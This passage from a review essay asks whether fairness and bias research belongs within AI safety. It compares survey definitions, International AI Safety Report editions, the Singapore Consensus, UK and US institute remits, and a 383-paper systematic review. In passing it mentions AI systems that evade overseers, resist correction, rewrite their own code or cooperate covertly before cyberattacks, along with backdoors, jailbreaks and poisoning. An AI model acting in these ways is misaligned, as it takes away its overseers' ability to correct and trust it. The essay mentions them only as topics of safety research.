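Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examine 29 directions of technical research for what each could contribute to preventing human extinction. They write that people rarely consider present-day problems of fairness, accountability and transparency to be safety problems, because these mostly pose no direct risk to people's bodies or property. But if AI systems gained much more influence over the world, they argue, ethical failures in governing them could become matters of survival, much as badly governed human institutions can already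 endanger the public.

The point about bodies and property describes how people use the word "safety", and it relies on the physical idea of harm that Fearnley and colleagues trace to older safety engineering. The prediction about survival is more interesting, but in their introduction Critch and Krueger support it only with the analogy to institutions. It is hard to see how a two-point gap in hiring would grow into a threat to humanity. Fairness is more likely to be connected to survival through methods for deciding whose interests a system should serve. Two chapters of *ARCHES* deal with AI systems that answer to several people or groups at once, and their designers have to decide what treating those people or groups fairly would mean.

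They include a research direction if people could use it in some way to improve existential safety, even if most researchers would pursue it for other reasons. A direction is therefore not excluded for being a topic in AI ethics. For example, their list of ethics problems includes transparency alongside fairness, and "transparency and explainability" is the first of the 29 directions.

Critch and Krueger add in the preface that they left out other social issues only to keep the report focused, not as a judgement of their importance. They chose extinction as the focus because it is fairly concrete and most people agree that it would be bad. Discrimination would be a harder focus because, although nearly everyone opposes it, people can still disagree about whether a given system discriminates, as the critics and designers of COMPAS did.

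In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues set out to revise and expand the 2016 agenda under four headings: robustness (withstanding rare events and attacks), monitoring (detecting hazards and hidden behaviour), alignment, and systemic safety (addressing dangers in a system's surroundings, such as weak cybersecurity). Their definition of the field emphasises long-term and long-tail risks. In choosing problems, they focus on cases where more capable systems can be expected to be less safe, or where the problem will probably become harder within the decade.

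Whether hiring bias passes that test is an empirical question. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the bias mostly reversed in the later models rather than disappeared. The study covered thirteen models and one task, which isn't enough to establish a trend, but its results give no reason to expect that better models will remove the problem by themselves.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't apply their rule to fairness. In a section on related work, they "strongly support" research on AI policy, privacy, fairness and ethics (the same words that Amodei and colleagues used), then turn to other papers "for purposes of scope". Their only reference for fairness is the paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro on equality of opportunity. Although they set aside fairness research, their discussion of alignment includes fairness among the human values that AI systems should learn, along with wellbeing and people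 getting what they deserve. They also suggest that research on auditing tools could become part of systemic safety if the tools helped regulators, so software for bias audits might qualify.

Amodei and colleagues listed six related problems in 2016, and some had moved into the core of the field by 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues made security a main topic, in the form of resistance to adversarial inputs and to backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. They also included part of the old entry on abuse, as research on detecting malicious use, and some work on inspecting models, which is close to transparency. Privacy, fairness and policy stayed outside the core. The emphasis on rare and extreme events probably explains much of the difference, since attackers look for unusual inputs that make a model fail, while hiring bias appears in thousands of ordinary decisions.

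### Fairness as a category within alignment

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, survey research on making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, which they consider a large part of AI safety but not all of it. In the February 2024 version, they list four objectives of alignment: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. They define an ethical system as one that respects the norms and values of human society, and their first example of a violation is bias against specific groups, so their definition of alignment includes fairness.

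How much space the survey gives fairness depends on how one counts. Its main chapters follow methods and stages of work, such as learning from human feedback, checking a trained system and governing its use, so none is devoted to fairness. A table matches research directions and methods to the four objectives, and ethicality is a primary objective for 12 of its 24 entries, but five of those are forms of governance, which serve all four objectives. The discussion of the survey's scope has a single paragraph on fairness, between one on teaching machines morality and one on values across cultures.

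Ji and colleagues say that fairness has a relatively clear definition compared with other human values. They define it as the absence of prejudice or favouritism towards an individual or group because of inherent or acquired characteristics. They acknowledge controversies, but readers could still think the matter is more settled than it is. The same hiring model can meet one criterion for fairness, such as equal opportunity, and fail another, such as demographic parity, and supporters of either could say they were only asking for an absence of favouritism.

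Ji and colleagues then sort fairness methods by when engineers use them. Some reduce bias in the data before training, some limit the unfairness that training introduces, and others correct what remains afterwards. To fix the hiring model, for example, an engineer might add more résumés from successful women, penalise the model during training for unequal true positive rates, or set a different acceptance threshold for each group after training. These methods are technical, and a survey could describe them in as much detail as any other training method.

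The surveys also describe a fairness problem with human feedback. Developers train chatbots on people's judgements of which answer is better, and if those people come from a few demographic groups, the system may learn values that others don't share. Some researchers use methods from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, to make the result more representative. Ordinary hiring audits don't address this problem because they compare how a model treats two groups without examining whose opinions shaped it.

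Ji and colleagues also explain how their four objectives differ from the principles of fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE). They write that FATE describes qualities AI systems should have, while they take the position of the people who design and govern the systems. This viewpoint affects what a survey covers. For example, a rejected applicant who wants an explanation or an appeal is neither a designer nor a governor, and accountability is not one of the four objectives. Raji and Dobbe's complaint about designers' intentions would apply here too, even though Ji and colleagues include fairness.

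### Surveys that omit fairness without comment

The *shallow review of technical ai safety 2025*, the third edition of Arb Research's annual map of the field, defines AI safety as technical work to prevent "future cognitive systems" from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". It lists many topics that it excludes, including misuse, policy, AI rights, general tests of capability, and standards. Fairness does not appear in that list or in the research agendas that make up the map.

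The definition does not clearly exclude a study of bias in hiring tools. Such bias is usually unintended, and its effects are not small if most large companies use these tools. The word "future" might rule out a study of tools in use today, but one of the map's major divisions is about understanding and controlling the behaviour of current models. Elsewhere the reviewers say they focus on the technical safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. This stated focus is a better guide to what they included than the definition is.

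Some of the agendas still leave room for fairness research. One is data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples. The reviewers say it can explain bias, misalignment and factual errors. Another, "Aligned to who?", covers technical ways of respecting the variety of human values, cultures and communities. The map lists 12 outputs for data attribution and 9 for "Aligned to who?", compared with 57 for attempts to provoke bad behaviour in current models. The 2025 paper in which researchers reduced hiring bias by altering a model's internal activity fits a third agenda, activation engineering. The map could include that paper because of its method, but it has no agenda for a study that only measured hiring bias.

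The reviewers' search method may have contributed to the omission. They went through alignment preprints, posts on the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment researchers) and a year of Twitter, and kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links. Fairness researchers often publish elsewhere and don't necessarily describe their work as alignment, so the reviewers probably never considered many fairness papers. They acknowledge that they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the topics. Even so, a newcomer could not tell from the list of exclusions that fairness had been left out.

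Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) call *Safety at Scale* "a comprehensive survey of large model and agent safety", and its April 2026 revision covers 706 papers. The abstract begins with concerns about robustness, reliability and "ethical implications". It then lists threats, mostly attacks such as poisoned training data, backdoors, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and the theft of data or models. The chapters of the published version are organized by type of system, from models that process images to agents, and end with open challenges. Neither the abstract nor the chapter titles mention fairness or explain its absence.

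The survey probably leaves out ordinary bias because it is a security survey, published in a series on privacy and security. That is reasonable, since a hiring model can be biased without anyone attacking it. But the words "comprehensive" and "safety" in the title suggest a much wider field than the one Ma and colleagues describe.

### Three approaches from 2026

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) deals with attacks, but it also makes fairness one of its main objectives. Security specialists traditionally protect confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with data) and availability (the service keeps running). The survey adds safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and control over what AI agents do. For instance, if an attacker poisoned a recruiter's training data so that the model rejected applicants from one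 ethnic group, fairness would suffer even though no secret leaked and the service never went down.

The survey ranks fairness highly but gives it a narrow role. Its framework maps attacks to objectives, so it clearly covers deliberate discrimination by an outsider. It is much less clear how it would cover the salary gaps that Keita and colleagues found, which required no attacker. The survey also lists fairness and safety separately, so it supports the claim that fairness matters for AI systems, but not that fairness is part of AI safety.

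*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness and AI safety, deliberately separates fairness from safety. It puts papers on discrimination, privacy loss, unaccountable decisions and the unjust distribution of benefits and burdens in an "AI Ethics & Fairness" class. Its AI safety class uses the narrower definition that dominates the safety frameworks of companies building the most advanced models. It puts truthfulness, reliability and explainability in a separate class because researchers in both fields claim them, and because general gains in reliability would otherwise count as progress on safety.

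The study defends the narrow definition on the ground that companies' frameworks use it to determine which risks trigger action. No other survey discussed here justifies a definition by its effects outside research. The narrow definition suits a study of whom AI safety protects, because a broader one would hide any gap between what companies act on and what harms Black people. It would suit a general review less well, because the reviewer would be letting a few companies decide what the field includes.

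Another survey, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), comes closest to making fairness part of its main question, although its subject is wider. It examines how researchers specify and justify what counts as socially desirable behaviour. It finds that broad overviews of alignment "generally treat normativity at a high level", meaning that they say little about why a system should follow one standard rather than another. An ordinary survey of methods might report that a team had trained a hiring model to accept men and women at equal rates. A survey of this kind would also need to record why the team chose equal rates and whether it consulted anyone who would be subject to them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety admits bias audits but tends to exclude such questions about what fairness is.

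### Which reasons justify the omission

If a reason for leaving out fairness applies equally well to another topic, a survey should leave out that topic too. The existence of a separate literature fails this test. Amodei and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both point to substantial research on fairness elsewhere, but computer security also had a substantial literature, and Hendrycks and colleagues made it a core topic. A separate literature does justify a short treatment if the survey directs readers to it. The six references that Amodei and colleagues gave in 2016 help somewhat with this. The single reference that Hendrycks and colleagues give, to one definition of fairness, helps much less.

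Limited space explains why a survey must omit something, but not why it should omit fairness. Excluding fairness "for purposes of scope" is nearly circular, because it gives the scope as the reason for the scope. Critch and Krueger's wish to keep their report focused would be no better a reason by itself, but they also state what the focus is and how a research direction qualifies, so readers can check whether they applied the rule consistently.

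A survey can justify leaving out fairness as a different kind of harm only if its own definition of safety separates the two. A definition based on accidents still includes biased hiring, because a model can discriminate against its designer's wishes. Limiting safety to physical harm would exclude biased hiring, but it would also exclude all other non-physical harms, including a chatbot's lies and most breaches of privacy.

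The focus on advanced systems is the strongest of the reasons for leaving out fairness. A survey of research on human extinction does not need to cover hiring audits. Critch and Krueger apply this reason consistently, and their rule would admit fairness research that could help govern powerful systems. The reason is weaker in the *shallow review of technical ai safety 2025*, because many of its entries concern the behaviour of current models and the reviewers never say how they decided which current problems were relevant to future ones.

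Authors can also limit a survey by type of system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers only general-purpose AI, so it would include a chatbot that ranks job applicants but not a program built solely to rank them. That limit is a sound reason to omit some fairness papers, but not to omit fairness as a topic.

| Survey | Year | Definition or scope | Treatment of fairness | Reason given |
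|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | Accidents caused by poor design | Left out, apart from a list entry with six references | Another class of problem; a full overview is out of scope |
| Critch and Krueger | 2020 | Technical research that could help prevent human extinction | Left out as a present non-safety issue that may matter later | No direct physical risk; focus on extinction |
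| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2021 | Making machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks | Left out as a literature, but named as a value to learn | "For purposes of scope" |
| Ji and colleagues | 2023, updated 2024 | Behaviour in line with human intentions and values | Included under ethicality, with a paragraph of its own | Not applicable |
| Ma and colleagues | 2025, revised 2026 | Threats to large models and agents, mostly attacks | Absent from the abstract and chapter titles | None in the abstract |
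| *shallow review of technical ai safety 2025* | 2025 | Preventing large unintended harm from future systems | No agenda of its own; bias named under data attribution | None specific to fairness |
| *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* | 2026 | Attacks on language models and defences against them | One of the main objectives, listed separately from safety | Not applicable |
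| *Whose Safety?* | 2026 | Safety as companies' frameworks for advanced AI define it | A separate class, outside safety | The definition governs which risks companies act on |
| *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* | 2026 | How researchers specify and justify socially desirable behaviour | Close to the main question, which is broader than fairness | Not applicable |

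## Fairness in government-backed reports on AI safety

The International AI Safety Report, the best-known official overview of AI safety, had a section on bias in its January 2025 edition but none in its February 2026 edition. The report grew out of the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and around thirty countries nominate members of an advisory panel. Few academic surveys have such backing, so survey authors may well look here first for a precedent for including or excluding fairness.

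*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024) described biased outputs, deepfakes and scams as harms that general-purpose AI was already causing. It included methods for reducing bias among the technical approaches to the technology's risks.

### Eight pages on bias in 2025

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists bias under malfunctions, between unreliability and loss of control, so a chatbot that rates women lower and one that evades its overseers both count as malfunctions. The table gives the page length of each risk section in the first two editions, calculated from their contents lists.

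| Risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation of opinion | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Unreliability | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | 8 | None |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Global divide in AI research | 4 | None |
| Market concentration | 5 | None |
| Environment | 11 | None |
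| Privacy | 5 | None |
| Copyright | 5 | None |
| Human autonomy | None | 7 |

The thirteen risks in the 2025 edition average just under seven pages each, so bias got slightly more space than average. *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller's 2025 network study of safety and ethics research, claims that reports of this kind largely neglect bias and fairness. The claim is wrong for this edition. The only support for it is that privacy also got a section in the chapter on risk management, and bias did not.

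Bengio and colleagues define bias as systematic errors that favour certain groups or worldviews, so they cover political slant as well as discrimination. When models screened résumés or wrote news, they often favoured white women's names over Black women's, though in some studies Hispanic or Black men fared worst. Language models responded differently to African American English than to standard American English. Image generators not told what age to draw mostly produced adults between 18 and 40, and one chatbot gave more conservative answers in languages associated with more conservative societies. Some of the best-known cases in the section, such as facial recognition and predictions of reoffending, come from systems built for a single task, although the report is about general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues also note that bias related to age and disability has received little study,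 and that the evidence on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups is still inconclusive.

The remedies these reports describe work only partly and can backfire. Google's Gemini depicted American senators of the 1800s as women of colour and German soldiers of the Second World War as ethnically diverse, possibly because its developers wanted racial variety and did not foresee requests for historical images. This failure closely resembles the specification problems that safety researchers study.

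Ji and colleagues had called the definition of fairness relatively clear, but Bengio and colleagues find no universally agreed definition and no settled way to measure bias. They note that it is hard to tell when bias against a small religious group has fallen far enough. They cite the impossibility results on fairness criteria, but add that a system may meet several criteria to a significant extent and that reducing bias often reduces accuracy only slightly. They say policymakers have to decide whether models are "safe enough to be deployed without threatening human or other rights", wording that makes discrimination a safety issue.

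### The narrower scope of 2026

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl issued a short update in 2025 because, as they wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the field was moving too fast for an annual report. In November, Bengio, Busch and colleagues (2025) published a second update, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, on technical safeguards and risk management.

The next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), limits its scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as issues that the 2025 edition addressed but that fall outside this scope. Readers can therefore tell that bias was left out deliberately, which they could not tell from the *shallow review of technical ai safety 2025*.

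Bengio gives two reasons in his foreword for the report's narrower scope. Rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and a narrower report complements other efforts, including a new scientific panel at the United Nations.

The point about uncertainty is a scientific reason, but it doesn't fit bias very well, because according to the 2025 edition researchers do not know how to measure bias in general or how well the remedies work in real systems. A better argument would be that bias did not arise at the frontier, since it appeared in simple risk scores long before chatbots. But that argument would also exclude unreliability, which is an even older problem in software and still has its own section in the 2026 edition. The term "emerging" also covers more than future risks, because Bengio and colleagues include risks that have already caused documented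 harm. Even with a frontier focus, the 2026 edition could have kept the part of the topic that new capabilities affect, such as AI agents that screen job applicants with nobody checking each decision.

They also appeal to the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments said that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. They acknowledge that governments also recognised fairness, accountability, privacy and human rights in the same declaration. The 2025 edition had the same mandate and covered bias, so the mandate allows a report to include bias or leave it out.

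Leaving broader concerns to the United Nations works only if the UN addresses them. The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about five months after the edition that had deferred to it. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains in that report. One is "human rights, information and democracy", which might include discrimination, but none has bias or fairness in its name. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, so he is well placed to notice a topic that neither report covers.

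Politics may also have played a part, but the evidence is circumstantial. Bengio writes that the change followed "extensive consultation", but he does not say in the foreword whom he consulted or what they wanted. The 2025 panel included an official from the US Department of Commerce, while the 2026 list of nominating countries includes the other 29 countries but not the United States. The British institute that provides part of the report's secretariat dropped bias as a focus in February 2025, the month planning for the new edition began. None of this shows that a government asked for the cut. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers state that they had full discretion over the content. Not every government favoured a narrow idea of safety, either. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, writes in his own foreword that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied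 to inclusion.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed in April 2025, has no section on fairness. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, limited it to technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI. They built on the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which has eight pages on bias, so they are unlikely to have overlooked the topic. Their closest reference to fairness is the word "inequality" in a list of subjects for studies of real-world impact. They use "biases" to mean parameters of a neural network or statistical patterns that identify which model produced a text. Roytburg and Miller's claim is therefore correct for this document.

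Some of the research Song and colleagues recommend could still help with fairness. They suggest drawing on social choice theory and developing methods to make AI systems follow the law, which in many countries forbids discrimination in hiring.

Song and colleagues don't explain why fairness is missing. Diplomacy is one possible reason, since they looked for points of broad agreement and highlighted "areas of mutual interest", in which rival companies or countries lose little by cooperating. Ideas of fairness differ between cultures, so the participants might have found it hard to agree on priorities. But disagreement alone can't explain the omission, because Song and colleagues gave loss of control its own section while reporting that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. The limit to technical research can't explain it either, because much research on bias is technical.

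At another meeting in May 2026, participants from 13 countries widened the list without adding a section on fairness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a new main area, societal resilience, and its seven policy areas include child safety, sexual deepfakes and the mental health of users. These harms affect individuals today, as hiring bias does, so a preference for future catastrophes doesn't explain why fairness has no section. The report lists equality among the broad social effects that researchers find hard to study, and it calls for more research on such effects in general. It also spends one sentence on a warning that many fairness researchers would agree with, against "pluralism washing". Technical methods for reflecting many people's values, it says, fail to address "deeper problems related to systematic biases and social power dynamics" and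 can distract from them.

### New remits for the British and American institutes

Governments have been more direct about bias when describing their own institutes' work. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government stressed that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025).

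Kyle presented this as a new name for the same work. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, he said the name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. He added that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" and that his own department dealt with such matters. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start. This contradicts Sunak's description of the remit, though it may be true of the research. The public statements give no figures for the staff or money the institute had devoted to bias, so it is unclear how much research stopped, if any.

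Kyle explained the change in a letter to a select committee, *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025). He wanted the name to reflect serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and he thought it matched what the public expected of such an institute. Fraud is seldom catastrophic, so he was not using the catastrophic definition of AI safety. He seems to have sorted harms by whether they concern the police and security services. That can be a sensible way to divide work within a government, but it is not a scientific reason to treat bias as a different kind of problem, such as evidence that bias has different causes from other failures or calls for different methods. The institute's remit is therefore weak evidence of what AI safety research includes.

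The timing was also political. Kyle said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and Fortune noted that he closely echoed a warning against being risk-averse about AI. Critics thought the government was giving up something valuable. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Security Institute still had its new name in July 2026, when it appeared among the contributors to the second Singapore Consensus.

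In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained in the announcement that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the federal framework for managing AI risks. It also wanted the government to buy language models only from developers that kept them free of "top-down ideological bias". These reasons are openly political, and they show that the administration was still interested in one kind of bias, political slant, which Bengio and colleagues also cover in the 2025 edition.

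By the summer of 2026, national security was prominent in the US government's dealings with AI developers. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, the government asked it to restrict a preview to trusted partners, to allow time to assess the model's capabilities, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). It had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities. In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but decided not to publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework includes any test for discrimination.

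## Searching the literature: a review of 383 safety papers

The search terms of a systematic review can exclude fairness research before anyone reads a paper. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers in *AI Safety for Everyone* and concluded that AI safety research covers far more than existential risk. Their review does not show that safety research includes much work on fairness, because they did not search for fairness, bias or ethics, and none of the eight types of risk they counted is fairness.

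### From search string to 383 papers

They used Web of Science and Scopus, two databases that index peer-reviewed work from many disciplines, and finished searching on 1 November 2023. To match, a paper needed at least one term from each of three groups in its title, abstract or author keywords. This is a shortened version of the query, in which an asterisk stands for any ending, so that "safe*" also finds "safety":

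```
(AI OR "artificial intelligence" OR "machine learning" OR ...)
AND (safe* OR robust* OR align*)
AND (design OR model* OR system OR data* OR operat* OR remov* OR ...)
```

The third group represents the stages of an AI system's life, from design to decommissioning. It probably removed few papers, because nearly every machine learning abstract contains "model", "data" or "system". Most of the filtering therefore came from the three words in the second group.

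Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had 2,666 papers from the databases after removing duplicates. This is surprisingly few, since the printed query should match any abstract that calls a machine learning model robust. ETO's count for 2018 to 2023 alone was about 45,000. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh probably applied a further limit that the printed query doesn't show. If so, another team would struggle to reproduce their number.

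They found another 117 papers by snowball sampling, which here meant following citations from 11 starting papers. These included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and a survey of machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data). None of the 11 titles mentions fairness or bias. *Concrete Problems* cites six works on fairness, so the sampling could have found a few fairness papers, but those papers would still have had to pass the exclusion rules.

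Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh dropped a paper if it was not mainly about AI, if its stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, or if its contribution was too specific to one application to be useful for AI safety in general. They applied these three rules first to titles and abstracts and then to full texts, and kept 383 papers, about one in seven.

### Four clusters and eight types of risk

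To see what the papers were about, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms occurred together in titles and abstracts. The terms formed four clusters. The largest concerns people and society, with themes such as health, trust, accountability and safety assurance. Another covers safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error while respecting constraints, such as a limit on the force a robot arm can use. The other two cover supervised learning, mostly classifiers that stay accurate when the data are noisy, and adversarial attacks and defences against them. Fairness is not among the themes they name, although the related theme of accountability is.

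They also labelled the papers by type of risk, starting from a scheme by DeepMind's safety team that sorts problems into specification, robustness and assurance. The table lists the eight types from most to least frequent.

| Type of risk | Labels | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | Some of a classifier's training examples have the wrong label |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | Nobody can tell how a model reaches its decisions |
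| System misspecification | 66 | Developers misunderstand what the system is for |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | An agent's goals differ from what people prefer |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | A robot breaks a constraint while trying something new |
| Adversarial attack | 49 | Someone alters an input to fool the model |
| Non-stationary distribution | 47 | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | An agent resists correction or rewrites its own code |

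The counts add up to 475, so some papers have more than one label. The 23.2% for noise and outliers in the review's figure is a share of the labels, and the equivalent share of the 383 papers would be about 29%. The number of labels grew quickly, from 10 for papers from 2016 to 117 for papers from the first ten months of 2023.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by method, this time putting each paper in one category. The two largest groups were 115 papers that tested new algorithms for ordinary machine learning and 86 that trained agents in simulation. Only 15 papers were purely philosophical, and 7 tested physical systems such as robots in the real world.

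### Broader than existential risk

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to the idea that work on AI safety must involve existential risk. They think this idea may exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it differently. It could also mislead the public into thinking that safety research is only about existential scenarios, and it could turn people who doubt those scenarios against safety measures in general. All three predictions about how people will react are plausible, but counting papers can't test them.

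The count clearly shows that published safety research goes beyond existential risk, a conclusion that needs only a large number of examples. To dispute this, a critic would have to argue that work on noisy data or safe exploration isn't really safety research, and some researchers would say so about part of it. The classification used for *Whose Safety?* puts the robustness of narrow vision models in a separate class for reliability, so many papers on noise and outliers might not count as safety, but ETO includes research on noisy or corrupted input. Even without the largest risk type, 365 of the 475 labels remain, and only a few of those concern human extinction.

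Claims about proportions are less reliable. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a summary of the review for the website Tech Policy Press, writes that "only a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction risk. The review labels papers that directly discuss existential risk as undesirable behaviour, and it uses that label 20 times, so these papers make up at most about 5% of the total. Kasirzadeh's claim seems right for this set of papers. But the share is smaller than in the literature as a whole, because much writing on existential risk appears in preprints and on forums, which the databases used for the review don't cover well.

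The word "robust" also brought more papers into the rest of the set. One of the papers kept was about a robust "extreme learning machine" (a fast type of neural network) for uncertain data, and another was about classification when some labels are wrong. Even "safe" can be misleading. Several of the papers study safe semi-supervised learning, where "safe" means that adding unlabelled data won't make a classifier worse. Searching the same literature without "robust*" would have given existential risk a larger share of the set and noise a smaller one.

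Researchers may worry about extinction without mentioning it. The review classifies work on mesa-optimisation, in which a trained system develops goals of its own, under "lack of control enforcement". Many people study that problem because of catastrophic risk.

Kasirzadeh concludes from the review that governments should treat AI safety as the latest branch of safety engineering, after aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity, and concentrate on failures that people can observe. She argues against the objection that present-day fixes won't work for a superintelligent system, saying that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps. Aircraft inspections, for example, grew into today's strict standards over decades of learning from failures. She also responds to the argument that talk of extinction attracts attention and money, saying that it does harm when it crowds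 out other research or weakens public trust.

The reply about aircraft is the weaker of the two. Engineers could learn from plane crashes because people were still alive to study them, but people who worry about extinction think the worst AI failure might leave no one to learn from it. Kasirzadeh concedes that AI presents fundamentally different challenges, but she doesn't explain how learning from failure would work if the failure were that severe.

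Fairness also plays only a small part in her proposals. She would require testing against adversarial attacks, model cards (short public reports on a model) and secure data governance wherever AI is used in "safety-critical or rights-critical settings". A hiring tool would presumably count as rights-critical. Of the three requirements, only the model card would be likely to reveal that the tool marks women down, and only if its developers reported results by sex.

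### How fairness papers dropped out

The query would not have found *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), one of the best-known technical papers on fairness, because neither its title nor its abstract contains a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The paper appeared well before the cut-off date and matched other parts of the query. Its title contains "supervised learning", one of the AI terms, and its abstract contains "data" and "remove", which both match the third group.

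If the paper had turned up through a citation instead, reviewers would have had to apply the rule about motivation. Hardt and colleagues wanted to prevent discrimination, and they do not present this as a need for safe algorithms. A reviewer could keep the paper under the harm-based definition, but probably not under a narrower one. The rule doesn't specify which harms make an algorithm unsafe, so reviewers have to decide that themselves, even though the review was meant to help settle it.

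The motivation rule is hard to avoid in a review like this, because without it the search term "robust*" would bring in a great many ordinary statistics papers. But the rule works unevenly, because reinforcement learning researchers routinely use the word "safe", while fairness researchers usually write about discrimination, disparity or justice.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's rule about applications removes a different part of fairness research. It would keep a general method like that of Hardt and colleagues, but it might exclude Keita and colleagues' audit of salary estimates for job applicants, because the results are about hiring. Much of the evidence on bias comes from particular settings, such as courts, clinics and banks, and the rule could exclude all of it. It would also remove a safety study that applied only to one kind of medical device.

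The review does include a few fairness papers. It cites *An Adversarial Perspective on Accuracy, Robustness, Fairness, and Privacy*, a 2022 article whose title includes the word "robustness", and a 2021 paper on FairRover, a tool for building fair models. More may be counted in other categories. A paper about a hiring model that learned to copy prejudiced managers could fall under system misspecification, and the monitoring category includes violations of ethical principles. In their discussion, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention "potential biases embedded within AI systems" among the concerns in the literature, but the review gives no count for that concern.

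The review is therefore not evidence that fairness is a large part of AI safety research, nor that it is a small part, because the search was not designed to find work on fairness. The two authors have since done a study of 3,555 papers that also covers AI ethics.

### The limits they acknowledge

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge several other limits. They searched only once, so the review misses later work, including much of the research on AI agents built from language models, which came after November 2023. They left out posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, a similar website, and included preprints only when snowball sampling led to them. Kasirzadeh's later description of all 383 papers as peer-reviewed is therefore slightly too strong, and in the review itself the two researchers call them "primarily" peer-reviewed.

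They also admit that they added their own keywords to each paper, which could introduce human bias, but they believe the effect is minimal because there are so many papers. A large number does help with random mistakes, since some will cancel out. It doesn't help if the annotators share a habit, such as labelling a paper on unequal error rates as a robustness problem, because they would make the same decision each time. A better check would have been for two people to label the same papers separately and report how often they agreed.

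The review does not list the missing fairness terms among its limitations. This is understandable, since its question was whether safety research extends beyond existential risk, but readers interested in fairness have to notice the gap in the search string themselves.

### Reviews with other search terms

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, did search for fairness. They began with 9,439 papers on generative AI by researchers at five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They kept a paper if its title or abstract contained any of 23 terms, including "bias", "fairness" and "ethics". Because the list also included general words like "testing" and "evaluation", this step removed only about half of the papers. They then used a language model to pick out the remaining papers that were about safety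 and reliability, which left 1,178.

One of their eight categories is "Ethics and Bias". They found that this research was far more prominent in the universities' work than in the companies', and in their summary they go further and write that only academic researchers now give it attention. But their chart omits the number for any category with fewer than ten papers, so a company could have published several papers on bias that don't appear there.

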